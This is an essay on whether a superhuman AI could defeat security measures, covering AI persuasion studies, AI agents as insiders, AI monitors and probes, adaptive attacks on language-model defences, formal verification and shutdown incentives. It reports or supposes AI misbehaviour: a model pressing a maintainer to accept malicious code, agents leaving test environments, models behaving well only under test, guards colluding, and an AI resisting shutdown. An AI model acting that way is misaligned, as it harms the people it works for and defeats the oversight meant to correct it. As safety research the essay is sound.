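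The difference appears when the bank closes the cheaper routes. If the money inside is worth $100,000, no thief would pay $2 million for a new class of attack, but one might pay $20,000. New classes should therefore appear first at the best-defended targets, and defenders who close the routes on their lists may make new classes appear sooner. Cryptography fits this pattern, since its designers closed the easy routes decades ago and AI models have found their most original attacks there. In ordinary networks, AI attackers have so far relied on familiar kinds of flaw, so a wave of new classes there is still only a prediction.

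### Knowing facts that the defenders don't

Someone who loses to a chess program can usually work out afterwards why its moves were good, because both players knew the rules. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a worse case that it calls "strong cognitive uncontainability". Here an agent uses facts that people don't know to form strategies that people couldn't recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's material on AI.

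Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house, for example, would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look like a pointless box of pipes. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which chills it. Even a very clever person could not see the point of the sketch without knowing how pressure affects temperature and that electricity can drive a motor.

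Rowhammer is the closest case in the security record. In 2010 an operating system designer could have read the attack program and seen only a loop that kept reading memory and never wrote to it. The program looks dangerous only to someone who knows that repeatedly reading one row of memory can change the next. But the designer could have run it on a spare machine and watched the bits flip. People can test most computer attacks this way once they have them, but they can't test a plan that unfolds over months among people, markets or living things this way.

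Some domains are small enough that extra knowledge doesn't help. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital accepts this but notes that every game and every computer is part of the real world. A tic-tac-toe program that could turn its transistors into a radio might get online and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The radio has some precedent, since researchers have made a computer transmit on mobile-phone frequencies just by controlling how it accesses its memory.

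Physics also sets limits that no intelligence can get around. Ordinary chemistry can't turn lead into gold, because it doesn't change atomic nuclei. Computation has limits too. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which at the temperature of deep space is about 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. An ordinary computer that erased just one bit for each possible key of a 256-bit cipher would use

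2^256 × 2.6 × 10^−23 ≈ 3 × 10^54 joules,

which is roughly the lifetime output of 25 billion Suns. A quantum computer would need only about 2^128 steps, which is still far out of reach.

This limit applies only to an attacker who tries the keys one by one. Researchers broke SIKE with a mathematical shortcut, and nobody has proved that AES has none. The one-time pad gives a firmer guarantee. Two people share a random key as long as the message and use it once, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper then learns nothing except the message's length. Every message of that length is equally consistent with the intercepted text, so a more intelligent eavesdropper would learn no more. An attacker would have to target the people who make, carry and destroy the keys.

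### Persuading people

Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman adversary that could show people information could very probably "hack" them, since human brains are complicated, poorly understood and have no security guarantees. The best evidence on AI's power over people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

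In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers assigned the persuader at random and didn't tell participants whether it was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

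| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight paid hours. As coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, and no individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

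The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This is weak support for the fourth premise, because the AI, much like AI hackers, used a known method faster than people could rather than discovering a new one.

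In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the comparison group, and canvassers from a firm that had long fundraised for the charity increased it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. On policy, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect disappeared.

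These participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested people who hadn't signed up for an argument. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect may have been small partly because the policy seldom came up, but anyone trying to persuade people through ordinary chats would face the same obstacle.

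Evidence from real political campaigns is similar. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes the example of a campaign in the 2026 US midterms whose chatbots got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters they texted. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

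This is more reassuring about elections than about break-ins. A campaign has to reach thousands of voters who have little interest in listening, while a thief needs only one call-centre clerk, whose job is to listen. The limited evidence on such targets is less reassuring. Prada's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammer and more often did what it asked. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that a model went beyond its instructions during a hacking test in the summer and tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The XZ Utils attack used the same method and took a person more than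 two years.

Some measures make people harder to persuade, but they mostly depend on whoever controls the conversation. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues, while a simple label did little. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that models could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to be accurate greatly reduced it. A hostile system would give no warning and ignore the instruction, so these defences would only work if someone else noticed what it was doing.

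### Starting on the inside

An AI that writes a company's code and runs its servers doesn't have to break in. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) notes that AI agents can act with legitimate credentials and improvise. A Trellix survey of 600 security chiefs found insider risk from AI agents at 95% of companies (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). Trellix sells security products, so it has an interest in a high figure, but few security chiefs would dispute that the agents are insiders. A dishonest employee is therefore a closer comparison for such an AI than a hacker is.

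Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In one database, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. In 1984, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, faced death threats after an assault on Sikh separatists, and officials reorganised her security to stop an attack from outside. Some suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she thought this would damage her politically. Two of those bodyguards killed her that October.

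Organisations also miss warnings about people they need. Before the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, he defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, and the army was short of officers with his training, so all his formal evaluations were positive. A company that relies on an AI agent for much of its work would have similar reasons to explain away the agent's odd behaviour.

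None of these insiders needed an ingenious technique, because they used the access their jobs gave them. An AI in the same position could do great harm without being more inventive than a human hacker, or inventive at all. The fourth premise therefore matters less to the argument than it first appears to.

However, an employer can test an AI model thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does, and withdraw every copy at once, which no employer can do with a person. Bunn and Sagan's cases show how thefts happened but not how often employees turn dishonest, and Bunn and Sagan call serious insider problems relatively rare. Whether an AI would turn against its employer is a separate question from what it could do if it did.

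Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action, but this protection works less well when the approvers are copies of the same AI model. If each of two people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt, and the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a million. With two copies of a model, whatever leads one to approve a harmful action will probably lead the other to do the same, so the chance stays close to one in a thousand. Even two people may not be independent. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, who were both needed to open the vault, and took £26 million.

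### Learning from defeats

Security has improved because its victims usually survive to repair what failed, as SolarWinds and the designers of TLS did. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new kind of defence fails against half of attacks, and that defenders halve the failure rate after each defeat. After five defeats, it fails against about 1.6% of attacks. But if the first defeat is final, half of the defenders lose to the first attack and never improve their defence. A defeat by a superhuman AI could be final if the AI took control of whatever could stop it.

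Defenders may instead get practice from weaker AI systems. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue AI agents. Agencies can write such advice because the incidents so far have left people able to investigate them. Cryptographers go further and invite attacks on their schemes before relying on them, as they did with SIKE, which was broken.

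Practice helps only if the next system resembles the last. Zero Energy stopped a July model but failed against two models released within months, so the earlier success was little evidence of how it would do against later ones. Engineers of space probes also get one chance, and they often succeed by refusing to tolerate any way for the software to crash, however unlikely. But nothing in a probe's environment is searching for the flaws they missed.

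### Three kinds of security

Schneier once distinguished between cryptography that stops your kid sister from reading your files and cryptography that stops major governments from reading them. Yudkowsky adds a third kind of security, which stops superintelligences from getting what they want. He calls it unobtainable, and says that even if people had it, they would find it very hard to know that they did.

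The best-supported point is about what we can know. Herley showed that no number of years without incident can prove a system secure, and this applies to a superintelligence as much as to a bank. There is also good evidence that attackers get around strong barriers by routes the builders never considered, as in the timing attacks and Spectre.

The claim that a machine could talk any guard into opening any door goes well beyond what any experiment has shown. AI systems have beaten expert persuaders in short text conversations, but mostly by writing more, and the effects faded. Yudkowsky's comparison of the gap between people and a superintelligence to the gap between mice and humans is pure extrapolation. It may prove right, but today's AI attackers have succeeded mainly through speed, persistence and low cost.

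"Unobtainable" is too strong if it covers every security goal. A properly used one-time pad keeps a message secret from any reader, however intelligent. Yudkowsky allows that some protection might be possible for a very restricted machine, such as one that only reports whether mathematical statements can be proved and sends out 20 bits at fixed times. Such a machine has 2^20, or about a million, possible outputs, whereas there are more than 10^395 possible text replies of 200 characters. He would still worry about radio signals from the hardware.

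The restriction also removes most of the reasons for building the machine, since it couldn't write software, run a server or hold a conversation. Nobody has shown how to secure an AI that does those things if it is much cleverer than its guards. Yudkowsky therefore treats confinement as a backup and relies first on building an AI that doesn't want to get past its other safeguards.

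## Why human hackers may overstate a superhuman AI

The third premise of the argument from hackers to AI is that a superhuman AI could act as an attacker, searching for a way past measures that people had put in place. Hackers choose to attack, but an AI would do so only if its makers had built something that worked against them. Those makers have far more control over what they build than a bank has over thieves. If the AI never becomes an opponent, the record of human hackers overstates the danger.

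### Whether training is a contest

Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), raised this objection in 2023, after Yudkowsky had argued on a podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Developers train an AI system by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside it step by step so that its answers score better. Pope points out that this process doesn't search for holes in the developers' plans. Attackers learn to get around a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it soon blocks almost none. Gradient descent doesn't adapt in this way, so a training method that produces good values 99% of the time keeps its success rate.

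Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution. Whether he is right depends on what happens the other 1% of the time. If developers used it on 50 models and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one came out badly would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

Pope adds that most kinds of work get by without a security mindset, the habit of looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions. A parenting guide that tried to prove that children would have exactly the intended goals would be terrible. Users try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but the chatbots don't steer ordinary conversations towards the tricks that work on them. Similarly, torture or starvation can make good people act badly, and people protect their values mainly by avoiding both.

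Pope accepts that a hostile AI would be a real adversary, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. One critic replied that developers need that mindset earlier, because their choice of training data and scoring largely determines whether the finished AI is hostile.

### Finding flaws without an enemy

In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant puts numbers on Yudkowsky's point that a strong search can find rare faults without any malice. Suppose a computer draws numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability p that a single number is above 4 is about 1 in 32,000. The chance that the largest of n numbers is above 4 is

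1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Numbers drawn | Chance that the largest is above 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

If a number above 4 stands for a plan with a strange side effect, someone who picks plans at random will almost never choose one, but a system that searches a million plans and takes the most extreme nearly always will.

In Garrabrant's other example, the goal is slightly off. The computer draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 hardly matters. With a million draws, the winner is almost certainly close to 1 with 0.499 and close to 0 with 0.501. The same small error therefore matters much more when the search is stronger.

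Animal breeding has produced similar surprises. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected beetle populations that had few adults. Some populations matured later or bred less, and in others the beetles ate more eggs and larvae. Wade had selected for low numbers without specifying how the beetles should achieve them, and no adversary was working against him.

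Ben Pace, in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, explains why this matters more for AI than for other engineering. A badly built bridge just falls down, but a badly built AI could be like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and collapses when it is too late for them to act. Pace criticises the AI researcher Yann LeCun for assuming that developers could correct an AI's objective once they saw bad behaviour. That works for ordinary faults, but a government that discovers a flaw in its computers because a spy is using it has already lost its secrets.

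*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* goes further, arguing that developers can already be in a contest with the AI they are training. If all their safety assumptions are true, the AI's intelligence can't hurt them, because a true assumption can't be broken by force as a lock can. If one is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover this, so the developers are in a contest with it in the sense that they would be safer with a less capable one. For example, developers might reward an AI for writing good code and penalise it for every vulnerability they find. Once the AI writes a vulnerability that they can't find, they give it full marks, and training reinforces whatever produced the flaw.

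A reader correctly objected that a nuclear reactor can fail because of a false assumption without understanding anything, and that an intelligent system could notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. Finding a flaw is different from wanting to use it, so the argument doesn't show that a capable AI would become hostile. The objection doesn't apply to the coding example, because the reward causes the damage there whatever the AI wants.

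Rohin Shah, whose views Pace was answering, replied that the systems people actually build are unlikely to pursue extremes. Shah expects them to be uncertain about their goals, and an extreme outcome is good for only a few goals. They should also pick up people's caution, and easily learn that people don't want to die. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extreme plan is worth 100 if the AI has understood its goal and −1,000 if it hasn't, while an ordinary plan is worth 20 either way. An AI that is 90% sure of its goal values the extreme plan at

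0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10,

and chooses the ordinary one. At 99% sure, the extreme plan is worth 89 and wins. The protection therefore depends on the AI keeping its doubts as it becomes more capable, and on its doubts being about the right things.

Shah also hoped that early failures would be survivable and would teach developers what to look for, but he said this optimism depended on AI improving gradually. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 are some evidence for each side. Developers caught them and could learn from them, as Shah hoped. But the agents had reached outside systems, as intruders do, even though nobody had intended to build an adversary.

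### What developers can do to their own AI

Developers can choose an AI's training, inspect its internals, and rehearse a break-in with thousands of identical copies of it. Nobody can do any of this with a foreign hacker. Developers also decide which systems the AI can reach, and can set other AIs to watch it. No defender in the security record has had all of these large advantages, but each has a weakness.

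The most basic advantage developers have over an AI is control over its training. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that everything an AI computes ultimately follows from its builders' design, even if the AI rewrites its own code. But developers choose the data and the scoring, and gradient descent finds a system that scores well. Pace quotes a warning from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that a system seeking influence would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.

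The defenders' greatest advantage over an AI seems to be that they can inspect it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that researchers can record the activity of every artificial neuron and the strength of every connection, which no brain scientist can do. Pace answers that seeing these numbers is different from understanding them, and that partial understanding may only move the problem elsewhere. If prison guards start watching the inmates who work in one office block, an inmate who was digging a tunnel there can dig in the next block. The guards get better work from the inmates, but the prison is not much more secure.

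Developers use their partial understanding of models to train "probes", small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes designed to handle unusual inputs, such as very long conversations, but says that inputs designed to fool a model remain an unsolved problem.

Even thousands of tests can miss a rare failure. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below about 0.03%. At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. More seriously, a model that can tell tests from real work could behave well only when tested, and then even a billion tests would reveal little. Jia Tan, the contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor, similarly earned trust through more than two years of useful work.

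Limits on access are the most dependable of the advantages because they work whatever the AI is like. But an AI needs access to a company's servers to run them, and developers who want more work from their AI will keep loosening the limits.

The remaining option is to guard one AI with another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the guard, or "helper", may be exploitable too, especially if the main system gains from fooling it. The main system gains most directly when it trains on the helper's scores, because training then rewards any answer the helper overrates. The danger is smaller when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. In the passage Pace quotes, Christiano says that a guard needs some knowledge advantage over what it guards against.

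Yudkowsky worries that two AIs might cooperate against the people who set them to watch each other. *AI safety mindset* points to mathematical work in which programs cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player would normally do better by betraying the other. Developers can reduce the risk by using guards that aren't copies of the AI they watch.

### A decade of failed defences

The best-studied of these questions is how easily an AI guard can be fooled. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on the tests of Mythos Preview, described the research to alignment specialists as a cautionary tale. An image classifier was 88% confident that a photograph showed a tabby cat. After researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, it was 99% confident that the photograph showed guacamole.

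The attack uses the same method as training. If L measures how wrong the program's answer is, w stands for the numbers inside the program, x for the pixels, and η for a small step size, then

training: w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

attack: x ← x + η × ∂L/∂x.

An attacker can adjust a picture to increase the error that training reduced by adjusting the program. This lets attackers search for bad inputs automatically, which they generally can't do with ordinary software. Defenders can run the same search to check their own work, so progress on defenses should have been easy.

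Researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very little progress. Carlini showed a defence from a leading security conference that had been tested with the standard attack, which raised the program's accuracy from 92% to nearly 100%. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences looked promising until 2020 but improved little over the next four years.

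Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve this one first. He also argued that attackers are worth considering even where there are none, because a system that a determined attacker can't make misbehave won't misbehave by chance either. By that reasoning, a security mindset helps find the worst case without assuming that the AI is hostile.

Language models make the problem harder in some ways. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that "harmful" text has no mathematical definition, that attackers can write anything they like, and that developers change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment. They acknowledge the view that newer models are harder to attack, but reply that this is progress on typical attacks and hardly any on the worst case. Carlini thinks text could turn out easier to defend than images,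 because there are far fewer possible inputs. But he said he could judge an image defence in two days, and nobody knew how to do the same for language models.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, usually after tests with a fixed collection of old ones. Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks around each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence that had stopped 98% of the attacks in a standard collection let through 96% of the new ones. Another, which relied partly on a hidden check, failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know how it worked and 95% against those who did.

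In a competition with over 500 participants, people beat every defence they tried. On a subset of the tasks, the best automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues stress that success required no fundamentally new kind of attack. The successful attacks were therefore new instances of known classes, and a threat model can list a class without stopping new instances of it.

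In all these experiments, people attacked an AI system, so the results aren't evidence that an AI would attack people. They do fit Pope's contrast exactly, since defences that had stopped nearly every attack failed once attackers adapted. They also weaken the hope that AI guards will contain a superhuman AI, because the guards are the same kind of system as those that Nasr and colleagues beat, and a superhuman AI would be a better attacker.

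### Proving an AI safe

Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace guards with mathematical proof. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They would still use neural networks to discover knowledge, because networks trained by gradient descent are good at learning. Another AI would then extract what the network had learned and turn it into ordinary software with a proof that it meets a specification. Chips would run only programs that came with a proof. The proofs would be easy to check, since a 300-line program can check any proof in standard mathematics.

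They also claim that proof is the only safe approach. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This reasoning is sound if the mathematics describes the machine completely. But a real machine can violate a proven property in a way that the mathematical description leaves out.

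Dalrymple, Skalse et al. (2024) describe a broader family of such methods, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". Each method has a specification of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. The speaker would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which relies on the lists of threats that proofs were meant to replace.

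seL4's model covered only a single machine and still left out Rowhammer and Spectre. A world model for an AI that designs medicines would have to include cells and patients. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A commenter replied that physicists fully understand the laws that govern everyday matter. That may be true, but nobody can calculate from those laws what a new drug will do to a person, so a proof would have to use approximations and show how large their errors could be.

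Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list this as an open problem, along with proving that a device would detect every physically possible kind of tampering and that its sensors report correctly. They are more confident about specifications, and say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A proof might have caught the flaw that let thieves use Microsoft's stolen key to open corporate mailboxes. But their tokens for consumer accounts were valid, so the system would have let them in while still meeting its specification.

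Proof is therefore most useful for narrow parts of a system, as in HACMS. It could protect the barrier between an AI and the controls of a dangerous machine.

### An AI that doesn't want to get out

Yudkowsky proposes avoiding a contest with a superhuman AI rather than trying to win one, and his rule is "The winning move is not to play". In *AI safety mindset* he writes that if everything goes right, the AI should not be an adversary, though he calls this a large "if". If a customer asked a security professional for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it, the right answer would be to ask the customer not to let the world depend on that system.

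In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky advises designers to start by assuming they can't confine the AI, and to ask what kind of AI would be safe anyway. Arbital applies this to an off-switch, saying designers should first think about how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then about how to guard it. Nuclear power stations have containment shells, but their operators still try to prevent meltdowns. Similarly, developers should keep an untested AI off the internet, but be astonished if it ever tries to get on.

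Arbital concedes that nobody knows how to do this. An AI told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it "can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If its designers add a rule that it should want the switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they add a rule that it should let people switch it off whenever they want to, it has a reason to influence what they want. Each rule blocks one way of avoiding shutdown but leaves another, like the filters elspood's client kept writing for its website.

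The security record describes what happens when skilled opponents attack a defence. On Yudkowsky's view, the comparison with hackers therefore applies mainly to the fallback measures, after the first defence has failed. The record provides almost no evidence of how often the first defence would fail, because banks, unlike AI developers, don't train their potential attackers.

One critical comment on *AI safety mindset* says the article runs together two assumptions. The commenter finds it easy to defend the first, that a system built to maximise something may do so extremely well, in ways its makers didn't foresee. The second, that using gradient descent to do anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence, is "considerably more speculative", and the third premise depends on it. Yudkowsky replied that training for one goal usually produces a system with a somewhat different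 one. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, and people ended up wanting other things. A capable system with the wrong goal might then pretend to have the right one.

Pope disputes the comparison with evolution. Early humans had no concept of reproductive success, so evolution could not have made them value it directly, whereas an AI trained on human writing already has a detailed idea of what people care about. But an AI can know what people value without sharing those values, as con artists do. That knowledge makes it easier to give an AI the right goal, but it doesn't guarantee that training will do so.

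Shah and MIRI's defenders agree that developers should avoid creating a powerful adversary, but disagree about how difficult that is. A commenter explaining MIRI's view under Pace's post described this as balancing on a knife's edge between disaster and irrelevance, and wanted safety methods that would still work if an AI became much more capable than intended. Shah agreed that such methods would be better, but expected them to take much more time and effort, and didn't know whether developers could spare it.
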